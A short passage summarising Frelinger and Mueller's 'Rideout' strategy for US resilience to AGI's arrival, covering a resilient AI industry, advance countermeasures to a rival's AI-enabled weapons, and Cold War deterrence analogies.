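Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first. Under their Rideout strategy, the country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing, AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not a plan for winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. They draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

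In the chapter on preventive attack, Mueller notes that a country pays for most protective measures up front, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. But spare data centers and backup power frighten a rival much less than new missiles do, and they are useful even if the weapon they guard against never appears.

Preparing countermeasures in advance would also leave the leader less time to build its weapon. If the rival in the example could build its countermeasure in six months instead of 12, the leader would have to finish construction in under 18 months instead of 24. If the rival already had the countermeasure in service, the leader would gain nothing from the weapon, however quickly it finished. Countries can prepare this way for threats that people can already describe, such as better tracking of submarines or attacks on command networks. Against a weapon that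 nobody has imagined, the most a country can do is keep several different ways to retaliate, so that one invention is unlikely to defeat them all.
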